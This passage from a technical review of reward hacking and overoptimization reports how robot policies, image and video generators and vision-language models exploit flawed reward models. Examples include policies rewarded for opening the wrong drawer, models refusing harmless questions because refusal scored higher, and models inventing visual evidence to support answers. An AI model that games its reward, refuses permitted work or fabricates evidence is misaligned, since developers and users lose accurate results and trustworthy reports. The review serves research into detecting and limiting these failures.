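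The second remedy keeps Robometer and changes the images it receives. After each execution, the simulator re-renders the eight frames that Robometer scores, with every object that the instruction does not name returned to its original position. The robot and the named objects stay where they were in each frame. If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new frames show it in its original position, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

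On the starting policy's drawer executions, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Because 0.19 is below the overall mean of 0.27, the check predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. The next table compares the policies after training, with simulation results given as changes in percentage points and physical results as rates.

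| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong-object failures, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong-object failures, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The repaired reward performed about as well as true completion. In the stacking layout where ordinary Robometer training had raised decoy stacks to 69%, the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. The benefit came from resetting the objects, since rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. Three stacking runs done that way ended with 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 test episodes.

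A simpler rule would give no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. Luo and colleagues tried this with a limit of 1 mm, and successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. The arm usually nudges a neighbouring drawer while opening the right one. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved by more than 1 mm, so the rule removed the reward for almost every success. A looser limit might work better, but it would need tuning for each task. Re-rendering avoids the problem because a small nudge hardly changes the picture.

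Re-rendering does not teach the robot to leave other objects alone. If the arm opens both drawers, the new frames show only the middle one open, and the execution can still get a high score. Counting both successful and failed executions, the share in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further rose by 4.7 percentage points under the repaired reward and by 5.0 under true completion.

### How far the results reach

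The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The physical trials cover only the drawer task, with three runs per reward. Both tasks had a plausible wrong object close to the target, and the starting policies failed most of the time. A more capable policy would usually have a higher average score, so wrong-object failures would need higher scores for training to reinforce them. The results show that the usual checks can miss this problem, but not how often it occurs in practice.

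The repair needs a simulator that can restore each object's position, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. The physical robot benefited only because its policies had trained in simulation. The method could also produce misleading images when the robot has to move an unnamed object first, such as a box that blocks the drawer, because the new frames would show the box back in the way.

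The check depends on the developer naming the type of failure in advance. If nobody labels executions that open the upper drawer, they are counted with the other failures, whose low average score hides them. The check also can't assess a failure that the starting policy never produces, since there are no scores to average. Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest that developers first test a scorer on choosing between finished attempts and rejecting known bad behaviour, then on limited policy updates, and only then train a policy fully on its scores.

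## How the failures compare with those of text reward models

Most of what researchers know about how overoptimization progresses comes from text. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced human judges with a "gold" scorer of 6 billion parameters because enough human judgments would have cost too much. The gold scorer compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, and smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold scorer rated the model's answers.

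They optimized with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes which answers come out without changing the model's weights. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

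With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

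### How scorer size changes the curve

Larger proxies produced higher and later peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The next table illustrates the effect with invented coefficients, using $\alpha=1$ in both columns.

| KL divergence | Gold gain, $\beta=0.5$ | Gold gain, $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
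| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 49 | 0.19 | 1.55 |

Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 to 20 and raises it by about a third. The two runs look almost the same early in training.

Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

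Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores selects partly for noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. They therefore attribute the fall in true quality mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the distribution shift described earlier. If they are right, fresh labels should help. The formula predicts that retraining the proxy $k$ times, at equal distances during optimization, adds a gain of $\beta d\log k$, although this can't hold for arbitrarily large $k$.

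### Direct preference methods and the amount of data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate scorer. It starts from the optimal-policy formula given earlier and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

$\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where $Z$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. DPO then scores each answer using the policy's own probabilities.

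The same pattern appeared when text models were trained without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat reference summaries. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL penalties, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data.

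Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The smallest model overoptimized the most. In DPO the policy is also the scorer, so a smaller policy means a smaller scorer, and this result need not conflict with the weak effect of policy size in the gold-scorer experiments.

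Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its scorer has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. They prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can gain more than

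$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so no answer identified from them can be better than the best of those. The KL budget $K$ sets a similar limit, and the lower of the two applies. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL and raises the ceiling on the gain by about a quarter.

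They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, and $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence that the peak score grows very slowly with $M$ than that it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

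*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reviews work that found not only a rise and fall but also steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, depending on how a scorer's errors relate to the outputs that optimization favours. In the robot experiments of the previous section, success kept rising, but so did wrong-object failures.

### Length, flattery and their visual counterparts

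An image generator with continuous outputs can make changes much smaller than swapping a token, which allows exploits that ordinary text lacks, such as fine noise. Hacking also occurs with discrete outputs, since Janus-Pro builds its images from tokens and still produced malformed objects.

Many text exploits have close visual relatives:

- Length resembles saturation. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They suggest that a scorer trained on data in which longer answers are better learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it past the point where it helps. Strong colour probably works the same way, since HPS training first made images vivid and then oversaturated them.
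- Flattery resembles stillness. Both can start with the people who label the data, some of whom prefer answers that agree with them, or slow clips to lively ones.
- A judge's favourite words resemble labels written into a picture. Wahi describes a prompt change that made a language model adopt an automatic judge's vocabulary. The share of its explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. The misspelled "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles was a cruder version of this.
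- Stray content appears in both. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how OpenAI trained a scorer to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The scorer favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them often. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), an image scorer favoured pictures with people in them, and the generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for.

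Length is easier to correct for than most of these, because words are easy to count. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the model still overoptimized. They also found that length predicted the implicit reward of small models much better than that of large ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features.

### Gradients and visibility

Text reward models are differentiable too, but a language model has to choose each token before the reward model can score it, and ordinary gradients can't pass through that choice. Gao and colleagues' two methods therefore used only the proxy's scores. Image and video generators don't have this discrete step, so developers can train them using the reward model's gradient. This speeds up both training and reward hacking, especially when the reward model reads latents.

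Training through the reward gradient also makes it harder to apply the text curves to images. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning already needed different formulas, and gradient training might need a third. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, well-chosen change can alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget, and the reward gradient is a direct way to find such changes.

People can spot many visual failures at a glance, such as an oversaturated picture or a person with three arms, whereas a fluent but false answer may take an expert to catch. That advantage disappears when the failure shows only across many outputs, as a loss of variety does, or when the developer looks only at average scores or success rates.

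### Measuring distance and true quality

For text, KL divergence is easy to estimate. Both the trained and the original model can compute the exact probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and the average logarithm of the ratio between the two results estimates the divergence. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the divergence between two diffusion models' finished images has no such closed form. Researchers use an upper bound that adds up the divergences of the denoising steps:

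$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big)\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) applies this sum to a video generator as a velocity penalty, with squared differences like those in Flow-GRPO.

The bound can be far too high. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that a velocity penalty counts changes in the path from noise to image even if the distribution of finished images stays the same. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) adds that only a small part of each update in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO raises the reward, while the rest pushes the generator in random directions. A run could therefore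 accumulate a large measured distance with little optimization of the reward.

KL is an imperfect measure for text as well. Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, although the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods. In an online discussion of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of them said that they had chosen KL mostly because earlier work used it.

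Some image researchers compare runs at similar reward levels. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained models with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared them on other metrics. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared image generators trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed training, but both kinds of run showed similar hacking at similar rewards. Likewise, in the gold-scorer experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold score as stopping early. Other image experiments, discussed in a later section, found more benefit from the penalty.

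A scaling law also needs a measure of true quality. The gold scorer provides one by construction because it made all the labels, but this leaves out human error, such as when the robot hand in front of the object fooled labellers. Robot simulators record what actually happened, but image researchers mostly rely on held-out scorers or small human studies. Kim, Jeong and colleagues made an early attempt at a firmer measure in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, which introduced a benchmark of prompts and images with human annotations for studying overoptimization.

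### No fitted law for images or video

Nobody appears to have published a comparable scaling law for image or video generators, though existing work does show the shape of the curve. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the held-out metric, PickScore, rose with the trained reward at first, then levelled off or fell. The video runs described earlier similarly lost motion as their scores climbed. None of this work gives coefficients that would let a developer predict the peak for a larger scorer or dataset.

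Results on scorer size are scattered. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that video scorers became more accurate mainly between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and improved little more at 14 billion. These results measure accuracy on fixed test pairs, not quality after optimization. A later section covers scorer size in image training.

Best-of-n would be the easiest place to start, because its KL formula depends only on $n$ and so applies equally well to images. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) already uses the method, generating images from many random starting noises and keeping the one with the best score. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) chose the best of 195 images, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.3, with several scorers, and describes how such a search overfits to a scorer's biases.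 A researcher could repeat the text experiment almost exactly by having a large scorer label image pairs, training small scorers on the labels and varying $n$.

### Language models that answer questions about images

Language models that take images as input are an intermediate case. They output discrete tokens, as text models do, but whether an answer is right depends on an image that the reward may not take into account. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao and colleagues used GRPO to train such models to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image, and compared three rewards.

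Most of these rewards are hand-written rules, so the study says more about cheap automatic checks than about learned scorers. The outcome-only reward looks for refusal phrases. It gives 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it gives 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing. The policy sees only the image and the question, so it has to guess the risk. If $q$ is the probability that the question is risky, refusing earns more on average when

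$$3q-1.5(1-q)\;>\;-3q+1.5(1-q)$$

which holds for any $q$ above one third. A penalty of 0.01 per word lowers the threshold further. For a choice between a 100-word answer and a 10-word refusal, it is about 23%. A policy that maximizes this reward should refuse many questions that are probably harmless.

The answer-aware reward reduces these points and adds points for words that also appear in a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward adds points for naming things on a prepared list of what the image shows, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained models' answers. The reward hacking rate is the share of answers it labelled as hacking, for example because they refused unnecessarily or ignored the image.

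| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, possibly because they identify harmless questions more reliably, so there are fewer cases where refusing earns a higher reward. But even at 32 billion parameters, with the outcome-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of answers below those the model gave before reinforcement learning. The trend also does not hold in every setting. Rogero reviews studies of coding agents and finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often.

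The study also introduces the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacking among the trained model's answers that earned more reward than the earlier model's answers to the same questions. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacking, and 50 of the 100 earned more reward than before. If 25 of those 50 are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, against an overall rate of 40%. When the newly rewarded rate is the higher of the two, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. This happened in several settings, including both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward at 2 and 32 billion parameters.

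Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates failures. The measure alone doesn't prove that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also a failure. If a model used to refuse a harmless question in 40 words and now refuses in 10, the shorter refusal gets more reward and counts as newly rewarded, even though the model was already refusing before training. The direct comparisons of answers before and after training are better evidence. Under the outcome-only reward, the judge's average ratings fell for both the smallest and largest models.

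### Invented evidence and unreliable checks

Some of the failures involved made-up visual evidence. In one, a model correctly answered a question about a chart but supported its answer with details that were not in the chart.

Checking the evidence by keyword raised the hacking rate slightly, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points over the answer-aware reward at every model size. The keyword bonus grows with the square root of the share of listed items that an answer names, so naming 5 of 19 items earns about half of the full bonus. A model can earn that much by mentioning a few nouns without using the image to answer the question. With 320 test questions, the increase is only about 7 to 11 answers per model, so its consistency across sizes is more convincing than any single difference.

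A VLM judge worked better. It read each answer along with the image and decided whether the image supported the answer's claims. Adding this judgment to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. But that test used chart questions, while the keyword test used the safety questions, so the two tests differed in task as well as method. The same VLM also judged answers during training and measured hacking afterwards, so a policy that had learned to exploit the VLM's errors would still have had a low measured hacking rate. The study has no large-scale human ratings to check the measured rates against.

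Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53%, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, a method that compares each sample's reward with the average of the others. They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward, so its hacking rates may have been lower only because it had optimized less.

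### Animations written as code

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking of a VLM-based reward and found no clear sign of it. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, they trained text-only language models to write Python code that draws a physical scene, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. VLMs then answer 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions about the resulting video. The reward is 1 if every answer is yes and 0 otherwise, including when the code fails to run.

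Training used votes from three VLMs on each video, and testing used a fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. People also rated the 7-billion-parameter model's videos at each stage.

| Stage | Passed by the test VLM | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After training on correct examples | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% |

The VLM's pass rate and the human pass rate both grew by a factor of about 2.5 during reinforcement learning, and people passed more videos than the VLM did. If the model had learned to fool VLMs, the VLM's pass rate should have risen faster. This is stronger evidence that the model had not learned to do so than the 88.7% agreement between people and the VLM, which the study also reports. So few videos passed that a judge that rejected all of them would have agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

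Several features of the setup probably made the reward harder to hack. The policy controls pixels only through code, so it can't easily produce the fine patterns that exploit a scorer. One wrong detail loses the whole reward, and an exploit has to work on at least two of three VLMs. Seeing the video also mattered. When a model judged another system's animations from the code alone, people judged 38% of those it passed to be failures, compared with 15% for a VLM that watched the video.

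The result covers only 150 training steps, so it doesn't show that the reward would hold up under stronger optimization. The test VLM also has weaknesses that a policy could learn to exploit. In 19% of its disagreements with people, it accepted important motion outside the frame. Code can also write words into an animation, which would allow the same trick as the misspelled turtles.

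## Telling reward hacking from improvement

A second measurement can tell reward hacking from real improvement only if its errors differ from those of the reward model used in training. Suppose training lowers quality by 0.2 but raises the reward by 1.0, because the reward model's error adds 1.2. The score from a held-out model would fall by 0.2 if that model shared none of the error, but rise by 0.1 if it shared a quarter of it, and the run would look like a small improvement.

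### Held-out scorers that share an error

Two scorers can share errors because they use the same encoder or because they learned from similar human choices. If a duplicated limb barely changes CLIP's vector, a scorer that uses only that vector can hardly penalize the limb, whatever labels the scorer learned from. The LAION aesthetic score and HPS both rely on CLIP. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, the LAION score also rose, although neither scorer beat chance at spotting malformed objects.

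*Guidance Matters* (2026) documents a shared error that appears without any reinforcement learning. Guidance strengthens a prompt's influence on a diffusion model by exaggerating the difference between its noise prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and without it, $\epsilon_u$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_u+\omega\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)$$

A large guidance scale $\omega$ makes images match the prompt more closely, but it also oversaturates them and adds visible defects. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score still rose from 31.45 at $\omega=5.5$ to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. Over that range, every scorer tested except PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor gave higher scores to images made with stronger guidance.

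The paper gives two reasons for this bias. CLIP responds to the closer match with the prompt, and scorers learn people's taste for bright colours from preference data. ImageReward has the same bias although it started from BLIP, so choosing a scorer with a different encoder is not enough to avoid it. PickScore does not have the bias, despite using both CLIP and human choices. Scorers with a common origin are therefore likely, but not certain, to share an error, and a developer has to test for it.

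*Guidance Matters* includes one such test. For each of eight alternatives to ordinary guidance, the researchers calculated how much of its effect amounted to a larger guidance strength $\omega$, then compared it with ordinary guidance at that strength. The win rates of all eight fell sharply. The researchers had designed one of the eight, which blanks out random words in the prompt, to raise scores without improving images. A similar control would suit reward training. If the generator can reach the same held-out scores before reward training by using stronger guidance, those scores are poor evidence that training improved the images.

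A held-out scorer also becomes less independent as developers use it to choose between models. A developer who tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the highest PickScore selects partly for PickScore's errors, as best-of-n sampling would.

### Benchmarks and combined scores

Most image benchmarks combine a fixed set of prompts with an automatic judge, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as a reward model. *DynEval* (2026) reports that two popular tests of prompt following, GenEval and DPG-Bench, often give high scores to distorted images that people rate low. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) compared six recent generators and found that GPT-Image-2 ranked first in human votes but only near the middle on both benchmarks. One configuration of the Boogu model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version the team deployed scored 0.85.

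*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one cause, which it calls benchmark drift, where generators improve while the benchmark's judge stays the same. The original GenEval agreed well with human judgments when it was released, but its error for current models is as high as 17.7%. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) continually generates new prompts, which reduces overfitting to a fixed set, but its results still depend on the automatic evaluator.

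These problems matter most when comparing strong generators whose scores differ only slightly. A large drop in one generator's score, such as FLUX's on GenEval under Flow-GRPO, is harder to attribute to the judge.

A combined score can also rise when one of its components falls. WISE, for example, gives aesthetic quality a weight of only 10%. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to T2I-R1's mixture of scorers, aesthetic quality fell from 0.5675 to 0.5195, which lowered the total by 0.005. Better realism added 0.013 and better consistency added 0.005, so the total rose from 0.3916 to 0.4040. VBench's overall score likewise rose in one of the video runs described earlier, although nearly all the videos stopped moving.

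### People, simulators and measures of spread

For images, human comparison is the most direct measure of the true objective. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a training method that scored comparably to Flow-GRPO on benchmarks but received significantly better human ratings.

People also miss reward hacking, as the robot hand in front of the object showed. Some changes are hard to notice without seeing the generator's earlier output. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports that its generator drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. This drift was hard to judge from a single image, so a VLM compared each new image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt. The comparison became an extra reward, so it could no longer serve as a held-out metric.

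Human studies are also often too small to detect a rare failure. Raters would have to check nearly 700 outputs from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failure rate from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

A simulator's internal state gives exact measurements, but only of the outcomes someone has defined. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, the 10.9-point rise in wrong-object failures under Robometer excludes successes in which the arm also opened the upper drawer. Counting those successes, the share of executions that opened it further rose by 15.7 points. The 20 mm threshold was also a choice, so Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 5 to 40 mm and found the effect at every one.

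Measures of variety, such as those in DivGenBench, detect a generator that keeps producing the same picture, but they don't show whether the pictures are good. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of text models, measures the distance between the full distributions of scores from the trained and gold reward models. It argues that comparing average scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which affect training most. Even if the distributions were identical, the two reward models could favour different outputs.

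### Scorer accuracy and robot training

It would be cheaper to test a scorer before training than to find its errors afterwards. Lee and colleagues examined whether accuracy on fixed footage predicts how well a scorer will serve as a reward. They trained a VLM to grade simulated robot episodes from 1 to 5 and saved checkpoints at different stages. For each checkpoint, and for the VLM before this training, they measured the mean absolute error on held-out episodes:

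$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat r_i-r_i\right|$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the predicted grade and $r_i$ the true one. They then used these scorers to train policies on three tasks from Robomimic, a robot simulation benchmark, until the policies stopped improving. As mentioned earlier, accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83, so accuracy statistically explained about 69% of the variation in performance.

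This is good evidence that accuracy matters. But the scorers were mostly stages of a single model, so they probably made similar kinds of errors in different amounts. Scorers with different weaknesses may be harder to rank by accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also trained a physical arm with RoboReward-8B and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. On the team's benchmark of 2,831 episodes, RoboReward-8B had a mean error of 0.665 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had a mean error of 0.906. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

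| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate scorer produced the better policies, although two scorers are too few to establish a general relationship.

Gemini's individual mistakes were serious. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the toy monkey apparently still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video in detail, Gemini wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled the drawer. For the monkey video, it described the robot placing the monkey on the towel. It recognized the objects correctly but seems to have described how the task usually ends.

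Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish such mistakes from milder ones. Over 100 episodes, an error of 0.2 could mean that the scorer gave 20 successes a 4 instead of a 5, or that it gave 5 complete failures full marks, which is much more dangerous in a reward.

The benchmark average also hides large differences between datasets. RoboReward-8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot. Many of the benchmark's failure examples were made by the same relabelling and clipping process as RoboReward's training data, which may have given RoboReward-8B an advantage.

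### Scorer accuracy in text models

Two studies of text models found that a reward model's ranking accuracy is an imperfect predictor of how much a language model improves when optimized against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on human choices after randomly reversing different shares of them. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine. They optimized a language model against each reward model and measured its gain as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold standard directly. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this fraction for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively.

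They also worked out what to expect if the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In that case, accuracy $A$ determines what share of each point gained in score is real. Their equations reduce to

$$\text{real share}=\sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

A scorer with 75% accuracy would deliver half of the apparent gain, and one with 90% accuracy about 90%. The actual scorers did not all follow this curve. The gold score barely fell for some pairs and clearly fell for others with similar accuracy. Accuracy therefore predicts results best when errors behave like random noise, and the errors of visual scorers often do not.

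In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 scorers on mathematics. They measured overoptimization as the area between the trained and gold score curves, divided by the area under the gold curve. They also tried 16 ways of building a test set to see which best predicted overoptimization.

One test from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for text scorers, compares human solutions to math problems with answers from an unaligned version of GPT-4. Scorers' results on this test explained at most 3% of the variation in overoptimization. The two kinds of answer differ in style and length, so a scorer can rank them without checking the mathematics. Another test used three correct and three incorrect answers to each problem, drawn from various models. A scorer passed a problem only if it scored every correct answer above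 every incorrect one. Results on this test explained 94% of the variation in overoptimization for one policy and 84% for another.

A comparable test for visual scorers would use pairs that look equally attractive but differ in the fault being tested, such as a malformed hand or the wrong drawer.

Kim and colleagues warn against simply choosing the test that best predicts overoptimization, because the one that did so in their study was not the best predictor of results after PPO. The most direct test is to train a policy on each scorer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this prohibitively expensive and predict the results from cheaper tasks instead. Accuracy also ignores the distance between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer, however accurate, can train a policy slowly if its scores barely vary,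 a problem that a later section covers.

### How accuracy can predict success and still miss a failure

The robot results and the text results are compatible because a scorer can become more accurate on average without improving on one rare failure. The table illustrates this with invented average grades from two checkpoints of a robot scorer.

| Outcome | Share of executions | True grade | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
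|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Wrong-object failure | 10% | 1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Other failure | 70% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean grade | | | 2.75 | 2.31 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 1.15 | 0.55 |

The later checkpoint has less than half the error, mainly because it recognizes ordinary failures better. Successes now score 2.59 above the mean instead of 1.75, so training should raise the success rate faster. But wrong-object failures have gained exactly the same advantage, so under weak optimization they should also become common faster. Across many such checkpoints, accuracy would correlate strongly with success even as wrong-object failures became more common.

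RoboReward-8B shows a similar pattern in practice. It had the lowest error of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, whose rubric gives the lowest grade when a robot handles the wrong object. But on the drawer executions collected by Luo and colleagues, it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same mean score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 overall. Training with it as the reward made both outcomes more frequent, as described earlier.

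Testing on the policy's own outputs does not solve this by itself. Wen and colleagues found that taking test answers from the model they were going to train did not consistently improve predictions. Luo and colleagues' pre-training check instead computes a separate average for each kind of failure.

### What to report about a training run

A sound report would let readers check for both a general decline and the growth of a particular failure. It would include:

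- The trained score and several held-out measures throughout the run, starting with the untrained policy. For each held-out scorer, readers need to know its encoder, its training data and whether anyone used it to choose the final checkpoint.
- Each component of any combined score, with separate results for different kinds of prompts or tasks.
- The rates of success and of each foreseeable failure before and after training, according to people or a simulator. Unwanted side effects should count even when the task succeeds. The newly rewarded failure rate can show whether the outputs that gained reward are unusually bad.
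- Human comparisons with the untrained policy on the same prompts, without telling raters which output is which. Raters should also see sets of outputs, to judge variety, and the highest-scoring outputs, where exploits are most likely.
- A control trained on the true objective, if one is available, with the same starting policy, optimizer and number of samples. Otherwise, runs should be compared at similar reward levels.
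- Several training runs per reward, with intervals that reflect differences between runs as well as between test cases. Luo and colleagues calculated their intervals this way.

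## Limits on how far and how fast the policy is optimized

A developer who can't correct a scorer's errors can still limit how strongly training optimizes the score. The two standard limits are the KL penalty and early stopping. Both leave the scorer's output unchanged, unlike SRPO and sharpness-aware training, which alter the reward.

### The KL penalty over denoising steps

At each denoising step, the trained and original networks draw from normal distributions that have the same spread and differ only in the mean, so the divergence at step $t$ is

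$$D_t=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2s_t^2}$$

where $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If training shifts the mean by a tenth of $s_t$, the divergence for that step is 0.005. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the usual objective, which subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of these divergences from the reward.

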